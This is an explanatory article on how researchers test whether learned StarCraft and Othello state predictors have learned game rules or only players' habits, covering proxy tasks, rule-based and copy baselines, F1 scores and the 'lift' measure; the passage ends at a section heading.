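# Testing whether learned game-state predictors have captured a game's rules and strategy

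## Background: what it means for a predictor to know a game

A game-state predictor is a learned model that estimates parts of a game that a player cannot see or that have not happened yet. Some predictors help game-playing programs plan, some give other programs a simulated game to train in, and some generate a playable game frame by frame, as Luo, Li and colleagues describe in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026). In all of these uses, it matters whether the model has learned how the game works or has only picked up patterns that happened to hold in its training recordings. Much of the research on distinguishing the two uses StarCraft and Othello.

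StarCraft is a war game in which players build bases and armies at the same time, each seeing only the ground near their own forces. According to Blizzard, the game's maker, producing a Reaver, a slow robotic artillery piece, requires a building called the Robotics Support Bay. A player who sees an enemy Reaver can therefore infer that the opponent has a Support Bay, or had one that has since been destroyed, without having seen it. This inference is useful because scouts usually miss the building. Hostetler, Dereszynski and colleagues (2012), in *Inferring Strategies from Limited Reconnaissance in Real-time Strategy Games*, studied 509 recorded games and estimated the probability of scouting a Support Bay, given that it existed, at 0.18.

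The player will probably also expect an attack. Reavers move slowly, so players like to load one into a Shuttle, a flying transport, and drop it among the enemy's workers. This "Reaver drop" can wreck an economy within moments, but the game program doesn't force the opponent to attempt one.

### Rules and high-level dynamics

The unseen building follows from the rules, which are what the game program allows and causes regardless of who is playing. The expected attack is part of the high-level dynamics, the broad course of play, such as army movements and build-up. These dynamics depend on both the rules and the players' choices.

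Rules and strategy are easy to confuse because two facts can be linked by a rule in one direction and by habit in the other. In one game that Hostetler and colleagues examined closely, a scout returned about five minutes in and found a Support Bay but no Reaver. Their statistical model's probability of a coming Reaver rose considerably, and the Reaver appeared about half a minute later. They regard the sign as unambiguous, since a player has no other reason to build a Support Bay. This inference depends on what players want, because the rules let anyone build a Support Bay and never use it. The reverse inference, from a Reaver to a Support Bay, follows from the rules, which require the building first. A predictor that had learned only that Reavers and Support Bays go together would get both inferences right.

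Even the inference from a Reaver to a Support Bay has an exception. Blizzard's advice on fighting Reavers includes using a Dark Archon to take control of one. A player who gets a Reaver this way may never have owned a Support Bay. A predictor that always infers the building would therefore have the rule slightly wrong, even though it would be right in almost every real game.

Skilled players use only some of what a game's rules permit. In *A Bayesian Model for Plan Recognition in RTS Games applied to StarCraft*, Synnaeve and Bessière (2011) generated every combination of buildings that the rules let one player own, counting each type once, and got between roughly 500 and 1,600 combinations depending on the faction. Many of these never appeared in their recordings of skilled players because they were too absurd for a competitive match. This is a problem for any model that learns by watching,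 since what the program forbids and what no sensible player would do are both absent from the recordings.

### Game state, observation and prediction

The game state is everything that is true in the game at one moment, whether or not a player can see it. An observation is the part of the game state that one player can see. In StarCraft, the fog of war hides part of the game state from each player. According to Blizzard's *Manual Starcraft* (1998), when a player's forces no longer watch an area, enemy units there do not appear on the screen, but buildings stay displayed in their last known state until the player's forces return. StarCraft II works in much the same way. According to Nebu's *Game Guide*, terrain and structures remain visible through the fog, but troop movements and new structures do not.

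In *Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games*, Synnaeve, Lin and colleagues (2018) define the prediction problem as inferring the game state y_{t+s} from one player's observations o_0, …, o_t, where t is the current time and s is zero or more. The task is state estimation when s = 0, which means working out what the fog hides now, and future state prediction when s is greater than 0. The two tasks overlap because locating a hidden army now requires estimating how it has moved since it was last seen. Their StarCraft predictor, the "defogger", predicts the types and locations of units but not attributes such as health, so its predictions can't give direct evidence about rules that govern health.

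An action-conditioned predictor is also told which action someone takes, and predicts the result. GameNGen, which Luo and colleagues discuss, generates the picture of the shooting game Doom in response to the player's inputs. The defogger has no such input. The difference is easiest to see for a predictor that has the full state y and must give the next state y′:

P(y′ | y) = Σ_a π(a | y) × T(y′ | y, a)

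Here a is the combined action of all players. The policy π(a | y) describes the players' behavior, giving how often the players in the recordings take action a in state y. The rules are represented by T(y′ | y, a), the probability that the next state is y′ after that action. A predictor without action inputs learns only the sum, and fitting the sum well does not determine T and π separately. Conditioning on actions isolates T, at least for actions that are common enough in the data. Fog makes T harder to isolate because the predictor must first estimate y from partial observations, and that estimate depends on what players usually do.

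### StarCraft and Othello

StarCraft has three factions, Protoss, Terran and Zerg, each with its own units and buildings. The Reaver, for example, is a Protoss unit. Workers gather resources, which players spend on more workers, soldiers and buildings. Some buildings produce units, while tech buildings unlock stronger units and further buildings. These prerequisites form the technology tree. Each player can have up to 200 units, and the game advances about 24 times a second, so individual movements look close to chaotic, though a practised human can follow the general flow. The game also saves replays, which are logs of a match that the program can run again. Researchers use replays to recover both what each player saw and the true state of the game, which gives them correct answers for the hidden part of the map.

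Othello is a far smaller game. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A legal move must outflank at least one opposing disc, which means trapping a straight, unbroken row of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the mover's colour. All outflanked discs then flip to the mover's colour. Players pass only when they have no legal move. When neither can move, the player with more discs wins.

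Othello players can see the full state of the game, but researchers give the network only the list of moves so far, not the board.

*MetaOthello* (2026) defines a game of this family as a triplet (B₀, V, U). B₀ is the starting board, V is a rule that takes a board and returns the set of legal moves, and U is a rule that takes a move and a board and returns the new board. Together, these fully specify the rules. They don't include good strategy, although a network trained on expert games is exposed to strategy in every example.

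### Why nobody can read the rules off a network

A trained network is a large collection of numbers, and no particular number or group of numbers carries the label "Reavers require a Support Bay". Accurate prediction does not settle the matter either. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, set out the worry that good performance may come from "surface statistics", a long list of correlations that does not reflect the process behind the data. They trained a small language-model-style network, Othello-GPT, on Othello move lists alone. After 20 million random but legal games, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. After training on championship games the figure was 5.17%, and for the untrained network 93.29%. (The championship set was also much smaller, at around 112,000 training games, so the gap between the first two figures is not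 purely an effect of strategy.)

These numbers are impressive, but picking one legal move per turn is a weak test of V, which returns the whole set of legal moves, and a weaker test of U. Different boards can share the same legal moves, and *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) cites later work that found Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board fragile in those cases.

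Li and colleagues also trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict the contents of each square from the network's internal activations. Their best nonlinear probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, against about 26% when they probed the same architecture with random weights. Linear probes, the simplest kind, had error rates of at least 20%, which suggested that the network did not store the board in any simple form. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that linear probes could read the board once researchers coded the squares as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A probe can therefore fail because researchers chose the wrong variable to predict. A nonlinear probe's success can also be misleading, because the probe may be computing the board itself from other information in the activations.

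Li and colleagues partly addressed that second problem. They altered the activations until the probe decoded a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. I think this is good evidence that the network uses something like a board, but representing the state of the board is different from representing the rules. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) proposes a stricter standard for such claims, under which the network's computation must pass through a representation of the process behind the data, and that representation must not be a trivial consequence of the data or the task.

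Researchers therefore mostly study the question through proxy tasks, which are measurable prediction tasks that stand in for a quality nobody can measure directly, such as knowledge of the rules. One example is predicting which types of building the opponent owns.

A score on a proxy task means little without a baseline, which shows how much of that score a simple predictor can achieve. A rule-based baseline uses handwritten heuristics or game rules and learns nothing from data. A copy baseline repeats the latest observation unchanged. StarCraft's display does something similar when it keeps showing a building in its last known state.

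Hostetler and colleagues compared their model with another simple baseline, the average number of each unit at each point in past games. For Probes, the Protoss workers, the averages were more accurate than the model through most of the opening. Nearly everyone builds Probes at the same pace, so a model can predict their number accurately without understanding the game. For Dragoons, a basic combat unit, the model was more accurate than the averages as soon as scouting began. But it also gave some probability to Dragoon production earlier than the game's rules allow, an error that the comparison with averages did not reveal.

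Unlike most subjects of prediction, games have a perfect reference. The game program determines which actions are legal and what follows from each one, so it can supply the right answer even for positions nobody has played. For Othello, a short program can compute the true board from any list of moves. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) also takes its labels from the game programs, and uses them to track 69 recurring mechanics, or individual rules, across 20 games.

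### Precision, recall and F1

Many of the experiments report an F1 score. Suppose the fog hides 10 enemy units, a predictor names 8, and 6 of those are really there. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, 6/8 = 0.75. Recall is the share of real units that the predictor found, 6/10 = 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so it is hard to raise F1 by guessing wildly. A predictor that named 100 units, including all 10 real ones, would have a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average of those is 0.55, but F1 is only 0.18.

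Plain accuracy would be an even worse measure, because most of the map is empty. On a grid of 256 cells with units in 10 of them, a predictor that always predicted "no unit" would be correct for about 96% of the cells.

F1 gives every correct item the same weight, however the predictor arrived at it. A predictor that correctly places five soldiers in their usual positions and infers a Support Bay from a Reaver gets the same score as one that correctly places six soldiers.

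### Four views and three disputed questions

Researchers differ on what counts as good evidence that a predictor has learned a game. One view, which Synnaeve and colleagues put into practice with the defogger, is that beating rule-based baselines on well-chosen proxy tasks shows that a predictor has captured the game's rules and dynamics. *Persistence Floors* (2026) observes that copying already scores well, and on this view only the lift, the part of a score above what copying would score, should count. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) test for the rules directly by checking whether the activations of an Othello network separate legal moves from several kinds of illegal ones. Others judge a predictor by whether a program that uses it wins more games.

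These views differ on three questions. The first is whether a predictor trained on recordings of people playing has learned the rules or the players' habits. The second is whether average scores hide failures on rules that rarely apply. The third is whether anyone can test the rules from the picture when a model outputs only video. Luo and colleagues point out that a health bar can look convincing and show the wrong value.

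## The view that beating rule-based baselines shows learned rules and dynamics

StarCraft-playing programs used handwritten rules to track hidden enemies long before anyone trained a network to do it. The usual rule assumes that an enemy unit is still where it was last seen. Synnaeve and colleagues used such rules as baselines for the defogger, a model that learned only from recordings. They wrote that to beat these baselines, a model has to learn which units and buildings occur together and remember earlier sightings. They also took success at predicting unit movements as a sign that the model had captured the game's dynamics well. How far these conclusions hold depends on what the handwritten rules covered.

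### From recordings to a grid of counts

For *STARDATA*, Lin, Gehring and colleagues (2017) collected 65,646 games between human players, mostly from a public website, and stored the full game state about eight times per second. They filtered out games in which the players left too much of their gathered resources unspent, which they took as a sign that the recording was corrupted or that the two people were experimenting instead of trying to win. Synnaeve and colleagues trained on 59,060 of these games, used 3,289 to choose settings and kept the other 3,297 for the final test.

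They predicted how many units of each type were in each square cell of the map, rather than exact positions, since people don't predict exact positions either. The finer of their two grids divides the largest maps into 16 by 16 cells. With 115 unit types and two players, that makes 16 × 16 × 230 = 58,880 counts to predict for a single moment. The coarser grid has cells twice as wide. They left out the first three minutes of each game, when players mostly follow fixed openings and rarely meet, and everything after the eleventh minute.

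The predictor receives the unit counts that one player can see, the terrain and both players' factions. It's an encoder-decoder network. The encoder uses convolutional layers, which detect the same local patterns everywhere on the map, to compress the map into a short list of numbers. That list passes through LSTM cells, whose internal state carries over from one time step to the next, so information from minutes ago can still affect the output. The decoder combines the result with the current observation to predict how many units of each type are in each map cell and whether each type exists anywhere on the map.

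Synnaeve and colleagues compared two versions. The ConvNet model has only the single overall memory just described. The recurrent model (Convolutional-LSTM) also has a memory for each region of the map, so each sighting stays linked to where it happened. Both are small (between 300,000 and 800,000 parameters). Neither has the technology tree or any other StarCraft rule built in, so anything they capture of the rules has to come from the recordings.

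The researchers trained models to predict the state 0, 5, 15 and 30 seconds ahead on the fine grid, and 15 seconds ahead on the coarse one.

### Four proxy tasks

Synnaeve and colleagues separate strategy (what kinds of units to produce) from tactics (where to send them). In their building task, which belongs to strategy, the model predicts for each type of building whether the opponent will have at least one anywhere on the map. Of the four tasks, this is closest to the rules of the technology tree.

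Two other tasks concern tactics. In the first, the predictor must predict, for every cell and unit type, whether the opponent has a unit of that type there. Synnaeve and colleagues expected success on this task to correlate with modelling the game's dynamics. The second task is the same but covers only units that the player will not be able to see at the time being predicted, and is meant to test whether the predictor can handle fog. A predictor could do fairly well on the first task by tracking visible units, but this would not help it predict the hidden ones.

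These three tasks use F1 scores. The network outputs fractional numbers, so the researchers had to choose a threshold above which an output counts as "present". For each model and task, they chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the 3,289 games set aside for this purpose.

The fourth task scores the predicted number of units in each cell with the Huber loss. If a is the real count minus the predicted count, then

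L(a) = a²/2 when |a| ≤ δ, and L(a) = δ(|a| − δ/2) when |a| > δ

where δ is a cut-off that the researcher picks. With δ = 1, an error of half a unit costs 0.125. An error of four units costs 3.5, whereas the quadratic formula would make it 8. So the loss behaves like a squared error for small mistakes but doesn't let a few enormous miscounts dominate the average. Lower is better. Synnaeve and colleagues average it over all cells, types and moments. Nearly all cells are empty, so the averages are tiny, and they mean something only next to other averages for the same grid and horizon. The network's unit counts also trained on this loss, so here the test and the training objective coincide.

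### Four baselines

Suppose a player's scout reaches a Protoss opponent's territory five minutes into a game, sees three Dragoons in one cell and a Reaver in another, and then dies. Half a minute later, another of the player's units passes the cell where the Dragoons were and finds it empty. At six minutes, the player can't see any of the opponent's units or buildings.

The Input baseline copies its input, so at six minutes it predicts no enemy units. Synnaeve and colleagues included it as a sanity check. The Previous Seen baseline keeps each hidden unit at its last known position, but resets the count to zero when the player looks there again and finds nothing, so it predicts the Reaver and drops the Dragoons. Most StarCraft programs use the Previous Seen rule in real games.

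Perfect Memory never removes anything, so it still predicts the Dragoons in a cell that the player has since seen empty. Those Dragoons probably still exist, and for a question like "does the opponent own any Dragoons?" removing them would be the worse mistake. Perfect Memory plus Rules also adds whatever the technology tree requires for the things already seen. For the Reaver, it adds a Robotics Support Bay, then whatever the Support Bay requires, and so on. Synnaeve and colleagues designed it to do as well as possible on the building task.

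Weber, Mateas and Jhala (2011), in *A Particle Model for State Estimation in Real-Time Strategy Games*, had already tested a last-known-position rule on StarCraft recordings. The rule averaged 0.669 on a scale where 0 is a model that forgets every unit as soon as it leaves view and 1 is a perfect tracker of every unit seen so far. That is a high score for such a simple rule.

A NeurIPS reviewer of Synnaeve and colleagues' defogger paper traced its three memory-based baselines to Uriarte and Ontañón's *Single believe state generation for partially observable real-time strategy games* (2017), which used a simplified war game. Their companion paper on StarCraft itself, *Single Believe State Generation for Handling Partial Observability with MCTS in StarCraft* (2017), describes a version of Perfect Memory that already includes inference from the technology tree. It is also slightly more sophisticated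 than the version the defogger was compared with, because when a remembered unit turns out to have left its place, the program moves it to the nearest spot the player can't see. In the example, it would make the reasonable guess of moving the three Dragoons from the empty cell to the nearest spot out of view.

### What the predictor scored

The table gives all the scores on the fine grid, 15 seconds ahead.

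| | Buildings (F1) | Hidden units (F1) | All opponent units (F1) | Huber loss (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 1.134 |
| Previous Seen | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 1.254 |
| Perfect Memory | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 2.443 |
| Perfect Memory plus Rules | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.16 | not reported |
| ConvNet model | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.488 |
| Recurrent model | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.430 |

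The recurrent model beat the best baseline on every task. Its lead was modest for buildings (0.94 against 0.88) and much larger for all opponent units (0.51 against 0.34) and for hidden units (0.48 against 0.26). The unit scores were still low. For hidden units, the model's recall was 0.49 and its precision 0.47, so it missed about half of them, and about half of its predictions of a hidden unit were wrong.

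No single heuristic is best at every task. Adding the technology tree to Perfect Memory raises the building score from 0.80 to 0.88, almost entirely because recall rises from 0.70 to 0.82, but it roughly halves the score for all units, from 0.30 to 0.16. The tree implies that a Support Bay exists but not where it is, so most of the positions that the baseline fills in are wrong. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of items predicted for every real one, which is about two for Perfect Memory and between five and six for Perfect Memory plus Rules. Synnaeve and colleagues compare their models with the best baseline for each task, which is a stricter test than using one heuristic throughout.

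Surprisingly, Input has the lowest Huber loss of the baselines, below both forms of memory, even though it predicts nothing about hidden enemies. A misplaced unit adds error in two cells, the one where the baseline puts it and the one where it really is, while a unit the baseline leaves out adds error only in the second.

The same arithmetic makes the network's Huber result less impressive than it looks. Suppose a hidden Reaver is equally likely to be in any of four cells, and δ = 1. Predicting no Reaver gives a loss of 0.5. Picking one cell gives a loss of 0 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise, or 0.75 on average. Predicting a quarter of a Reaver in each cell gives 0.375. The network can spread its predictions like this, but the baselines can't because they predict whole units. Some of the drop from 1.134 to 0.430 therefore comes from hedging, and a heuristic that predicted fractions of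 units might achieve part of it without containing any more knowledge of StarCraft.

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *DefogGAN*, found a similar split between measures. They tested several networks on professional StarCraft games against a baseline that accumulates everything seen so far. An encoder-decoder of the defogger's general type had a lower squared error than the baseline (0.00311 against 0.00370) but a far worse F1 (0.682 against 0.850). DefogGAN itself cut the squared error by 44% but barely improved on the baseline's F1, at 0.856. They attribute this to F1 measuring only whether a unit type is present in a cell, not how many units there are. Their F1 also includes the player's own units, which are always visible, so the baseline starts from a high score. The choice of measure therefore determines whether DefogGAN appears to have learned a great deal beyond memory or almost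 nothing.

### How steady the numbers are

On the fine grid, the recurrent model's score for all units stays between 0.47 and 0.52 from 0 to 30 seconds ahead, while the best baseline's stays between 0.33 and 0.35. The gap is smaller on the coarse grid, where the recurrent model scores 0.62 for all units and 0.56 for hidden ones, compared with 0.53 and 0.47 for the best baseline. Synnaeve and colleagues expected this, because small movements no longer carry a unit into another cell, so remembering its old position is more often good enough. On the same grid, the ConvNet model only equals the best baseline for all units, at 0.53.

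Some of the published figures are inconsistent. For predictions 0 and 5 seconds ahead on the fine grid, the main results table gives the ConvNet model a score of 0.44 for all units, while the appendix gives 0.52. The scores for hidden units and buildings in the same rows also differ, as does the ConvNet model's Huber loss on the coarse grid. One reviewer found it curious that the ConvNet model seemed to improve as the horizon grew. The appendix is probably right, because with its figures the score falls from 0.52 to 0.48 instead.

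Something is also wrong with the baselines at 0 seconds, where all their scores are identical to those at 5 seconds. Input has a precision of 0.63 at 0 seconds, even though any unit the player can currently see must exist. When Jeong and colleagues scored the current observation against the current state, they got a precision of exactly 1. The 15-second rows on the fine grid agree between the main table and the appendix, and are the safest to rely on.

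Chance in training also affects the scores. The recurrent model scores 0.89 on buildings for the present and 0.95 for 5 seconds ahead. The future is surely no easier to predict than the present, so this 0.06 difference presumably comes from chance in training a separate model for each horizon. The difference is as large as the recurrent model's advantage over Perfect Memory plus Rules on buildings at 15 seconds. The model's lead on units is more robust, at 0.14 or more on the fine grid at every horizon.

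### The inference at its strongest

The case for this method rests on knowing exactly what each baseline lacks, rather than on beating "simple rules" in general. If a program without some ability can score x on a task, only a score above x can be evidence of that ability.

On the building task, a baseline that copies the current view scores 0.39. Remembering everything ever seen raises the score to 0.80, and adding the technology tree raises it to 0.88. The last two baselines differ only in the tree, so the tree adds 0.08 for a program with a perfect memory and no other knowledge of the game. The recurrent model scored 0.94, although it had to learn from the recordings both how to remember and anything resembling the tree. It must therefore be getting something right that neither memory nor the technology tree supplies.

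The recall figures allow a slightly stronger conclusion, at least if one treats these averages as simple counts. Out of every 100 building types that opponents own, Perfect Memory finds 70 and the technology tree adds 12, which leaves 18 that neither of them reveals. The recurrent model finds 92. If it had found all 70 and all 18 but none of the 12, its total would be only 88. So its correct predictions must include at least 4 of the 12 buildings that the rules imply, and very likely most of them. (Whether it gets them through something like the rule, or because nearly every player owns those buildings by that point in the game, is a separate question.)

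The unit tasks support a similar argument about dynamics. Previous Seen records where a unit was but doesn't predict where it will go. A predictor that only remembered sightings would have the same limitation, so the increase from 0.26 to 0.48 on hidden units suggests that the network has learned something about where units go while out of sight, or where players usually keep them.

Without such baselines, a good prediction is hard to interpret. Kahng, Jeong and colleagues (2018), in *Clear the Fog*, built a similar StarCraft predictor but did not compare its predictions with a rule-based baseline. They showed maps of predicted and real units side by side and noted that the network predicts Probes accurately in most cases. But Hostetler and colleagues found that plain averages already predict the number of Probes well, so an accurate map of Probes is weak evidence that the network has learned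 the game's rules or dynamics.

Researchers who audit tests in other parts of machine learning have come to the same principle. *Safety, or Just Capability?* is a good illustration of what can go wrong with F1 in particular. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines a test in which language models judge whether records of an AI agent's behavior are unsafe. Answering "unsafe" every time, without reading anything, earns an F1 of 0.690 and outranks five real models. If a share π of the items are positive, this constant answer always earns

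F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

A rule that predicts a unit in every entry of a StarCraft grid would have an F1 of about 0.004 on the data of Jeong and colleagues, where an average of 141 out of 67,584 entries contain a unit. The same approach could score much higher on the building task, because an opponent may own a sizeable share of the building types available to that faction. If the share were a third, naming every type would score 0.5. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), which audits how language models grade explanations of what parts of a network do, recommends reporting every score alongside that of the best rule that ignores the explanation. In its data, a rule that only counts marks in the text scored 0.969, against 0.838 for the language models.

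StarCraft research has not moved in this direction. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared its predictor's output with a copy baseline and two language models not trained on the game's dynamics. It did not include a comparison with handwritten rules that use memory or inference.

### The reviewers' objection

All three NeurIPS reviewers saw some merit in the defogger, but two thought its baselines were too easy to beat. One called them "simple, rule-based, and myopic" and complained that they learn nothing from the training data, while the network uses all of it. This reviewer wanted a comparison with a classical prediction model. The reviewer also disputed the claim that units move erratically, writing that units follow paths, which a baseline could try to infer from the recordings. The other critic called the baselines "too simple"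 without suggesting replacements, and also recommended a statistical analysis.

This objection is more serious than a general wish for harder tests because it challenges the inference itself. A baseline's score proves that a certain level is reachable without some ability, but not that it is the highest level reachable without it. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) makes this point about tests of video understanding. Its simple heuristics answer multiple-choice questions without the video by exploiting regularities in the wording of the options, yet a language model given only the same questions and options scores higher on every benchmark. In the defogger's case, the baseline reaches 0.88 using memory and the technology tree, without learning. The argument depends on how high a learned model could score with no grasp of the rules, which is unknown.

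Synnaeve and colleagues did try one learned baseline, a nearest-neighbour method, which looks up the recorded situations most similar to the current one and predicts what happened in those. They mention that it did worse than the handwritten rules in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. This only weakly answers the objection. Two games of StarCraft almost never have the same units in the same cells, so it is hard to find useful matches by comparing tens of thousands of counts, and the method's failure is little evidence of how other simple learners would do.

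A better candidate for the baseline had been published seven years earlier, in a paper that Synnaeve and colleagues cite. In it, Weber and colleagues moved from their last-known-position rule to a model with a handful of learned parameters. When an enemy unit leaves view, the model replaces it with a point that continues in the direction the unit was moving and is pulled towards nearby narrow passages in the terrain. The point has a weight that starts at 1 and falls steadily. The researchers fitted the speeds and decay rates to recorded games. In games between Protoss and Zerg, the weight reached zero after about 22 seconds for a ground attacker and about 6 seconds for a flying attacker, but did not fall for buildings and workers. Averaged over all match-ups, the model raised accuracy from 0.669 to 0.739 on the scale from forgetting everything to perfect tracking.

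This model does what the second reviewer asked for, since it learns from recordings and infers a path. Its falling weights also produce fractional predictions, which could lower its Huber loss when the outcome is uncertain, much as the network's do. Beating this model by a wide margin, unlike beating Previous Seen, would show that the defogger had learned more about movement than that units keep going and that this assumption becomes less reliable over time.

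How much difference a good simple baseline makes varies a lot between problems, but it is often large. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, took 36 prediction tasks from studies in leading scientific journals, each of which had introduced a deep-learning method. They asked a language model, Claude Opus 5, to write a reasonable baseline for each task, with a time limit of 30 minutes and no specialised hardware. Then they worked out how much of the published method's advantage the baseline recovered:

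strength = (baseline − trivial) / (deep-learning method − trivial)

Here "trivial" means the score of a constant guess or of a fixed rule not fitted to data. The median strength was 95.5%, and on 12 of the 36 tasks the baseline equalled or beat the published method. Some of these baselines are only loosely "simple", because the language model could train neural networks and sometimes did. Still, many published gains evidently could have been achieved with much simpler methods than the original researchers used.

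The same formula can be applied to the defogger's results, with Input as the trivial predictor and the best handwritten rule as the baseline. For buildings 15 seconds ahead, the strength is (0.88 − 0.39) / (0.94 − 0.39) = 0.89, so the rule achieves most of the network's improvement over Input. The strength is 0.54 for hidden units and 0.41 for all units. The rules fall far short of the network on these unit tasks, where a simple learned baseline would also be most informative. Ellington and colleagues' tasks come from the physical and life sciences, so their median can't be carried over to StarCraft. But their procedure requires few resources and the defogger's recordings are public, so the procedure could be applied to the defogger.

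### A stronger set of rules and a missing reference

Handwritten rules can also use much more than memory and the technology tree. *A Reasoning-based Defogger for Opponent Army Composition Inference under Partial Observability* (Pan, 2020) describes a program that predicts how many units of each type an opponent will have by calculating how fast the opponent can build them.

One of Pan's examples involves Zealots, the basic Protoss foot soldiers. A building called a Gateway produces them one at a time, and each takes 25 seconds. In a game against a program that attacks early with Zealots, Pan's program had seen three by one point and saw two more 40 seconds later. A single Gateway would have needed 50 seconds to produce two, so the opponent must have had at least two Gateways, and the scout had seen two. From the number of Gateways, the program can predict when the next Zealots will be ready.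 It also simulates likely battles to estimate losses, and if the current game resembles earlier ones against the same opponent, it uses the typical counts from those games.

This inference follows from the game's rules, but none of the defogger's baselines can make it. It also wouldn't improve scores on the defogger's building task, which is to predict only whether the opponent has a Gateway, not how many. The best possible rule-based baseline for StarCraft would therefore outperform Perfect Memory plus Rules, by an unknown margin.

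Pan tested the program in three games against Locutus, a strong StarCraft program that adapts its strategy. The comparison included three standard methods for forecasting a series of numbers: ARIMA, a statistical method that extrapolates from recent values and trends; a small neural network fitted to the counts seen so far; and an exponential growth curve. Pan also used two reference points. One is the average Protoss opponent, computed from games against all the Protoss programs on a public ladder, without any observation of the current opponent. The other is the true count from the game's own log, which represents full visibility and provides the correct answers. The table gives the root-mean-square error in units, so lower is better. A "step" is one interval in the series.

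| Game, unit and horizon | ARIMA | Small neural network | Growth curve | Pan's program | Average opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, Dragoons, 1 step | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Game 1, Dragoons, 12 steps | 4.1 | 4.3 | 9.1 | 3.1 | 9.0 |
| Game 2, Zealots, 1 step | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Game 2, Zealots, 12 steps | 1.3 | 1.4 | 132.0 | 0.8 | 4.7 |
| Game 3, Dragoons, 1 step | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
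| Game 3, Dragoons, 12 steps | 4.5 | 5.8 | 28,639.0 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

Pan's program was the most accurate in five of the six rows, and its advantage is clearest at the longer horizon. The growth curve doesn't account for the game's limits, so after the number of Dragoons rose, it predicted tens of thousands of them.

This is weak evidence about learned predictors. Each row covers one game and one type of unit, and all three games are against the same opponent. The small neural network learned only from the current game's counts, while the defogger learned from tens of thousands of games. Pan did not test the defogger, but criticized Synnaeve and colleagues for comparing only overall unit counts and not the count of each type. That criticism applies to their plot of total army size but not to their main scores, which treat every unit type separately.

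The average opponent is the more useful baseline for judging the defogger. Like the averages that Hostetler and colleagues used, it shows how accurate predictions can be when they rely only on what opponents usually do. In the third game, at 12 steps, the average opponent had an error of 2.1 Dragoons, less than half that of ARIMA or the small neural network, even though both of those used information from the actual game.

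Synnaeve and colleagues report no such reference, though one would be easy to compute from their recordings by listing the buildings that players of each faction usually own at each minute. If that list scored 0.6 on the building task, the defogger's 0.94 would have to come largely from its observations of the current game, but if the list scored 0.9, the defogger's score would show little more than that it had learned how people usually play.

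## The view that a score counts only above what copying earns

The first move in Othello always adds one disc and flips one, so it changes two of the 64 squares. A predictor that repeated the starting board would get the other 62 right, for an accuracy of 97%. StarCraft also changes little from one step to the next, because soldiers move only a short distance while buildings and terrain stay where they are.

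In *SCRATCHWORLD*, Lin and Zhang (2026) measured this effect in small programs written in Scratch, a programming language for beginners. In one of the two published versions of their test, a program's state had about 236 fields on average, such as a character's position or a hidden counter, and a single step changed about 8.5 of them. On 265 one-step tasks, repeating the old state gave the right value for an estimated 98.0% of fields but predicted none of the changes.

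A raw score therefore depends on both how little the game changes and how much of that change the predictor gets right. On the view in this section, only the part above copying's score is evidence of learning. *Persistence Floors* starts with a model for a simulated navigation task. The model explained 97.94% of the variance in the values it had to predict, but copying the previous values explained 99.62%, so the model's squared error was 5.4 times as large.

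### Floor and lift

The predictors in *Persistence Floors* don't predict units or squares. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and the predictor estimates the next list from the earlier ones and the action taken. Let z_t be the true list at step t, ẑ_t the prediction, and z̄ the average of all the true lists. Three average squared errors matter:

A = average of ‖ẑ_t − z_t‖², the model's error

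B = average of ‖z_{t−1} − z_t‖², copying's error

S = average of ‖z̄ − z_t‖², the error of always predicting the average

The usual score is R² = 1 − A/S. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that does no better than predicting the average every time, and it has no lower limit. Copying's score on the same scale is the floor:

floor = 1 − B/S

Lift is the share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score that the model covers:

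lift = (R² − floor) / (1 − floor) = (B/S − A/S) / (B/S) = 1 − A/B

Suppose S = 100 and B = 4, so the floor is 0.96. A model with A = 2 has an R² of 0.98 and a lift of 0.5, because its error is half of copying's. A model with A = 6 has nearly the same R², 0.94, but its lift is −0.5, because its error is one and a half times copying's. Weather forecasters have used this formula for decades to compare forecasts with the assumption that tomorrow will be like today.

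The floor depends on how fast the values change. If their average and spread stay steady over time, and ρ is the correlation between one step and the next, then B = 2S(1 − ρ) and

floor = 2ρ − 1

A correlation of 0.98 gives the floor of 0.96 in the example. The formula doesn't involve the predictor, so researchers can calculate the floor before they train one. They can also raise the floor by accident, because recording the game state at shorter intervals makes successive steps more alike. This raises the score of copying and of any model that has learned to copy.

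S cancels out of the formula for lift, which helps because S depends on an arbitrary choice. DINO-WM, one of the models in the study, divides each image into 196 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. A researcher can measure S around the average of each of the 384 numbers or around the average of each patch. The choice changes S, but it changes the prediction errors only by a constant factor that affects A and B equally. For an untrained DINO-WM predictor on a maze task, R² was −0.57 with the first choice and 0.54 with the second, while lift was −28.39 with both.

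Lift removes the effect of scaling, but researchers still have to decide which errors matter. If they average the patches together before comparing prediction and truth, the errors change, and so does the lift. For the trained DINO-WM on a block-pushing task, the lift falls from 0.81 to 0.74.

### Copying against released models

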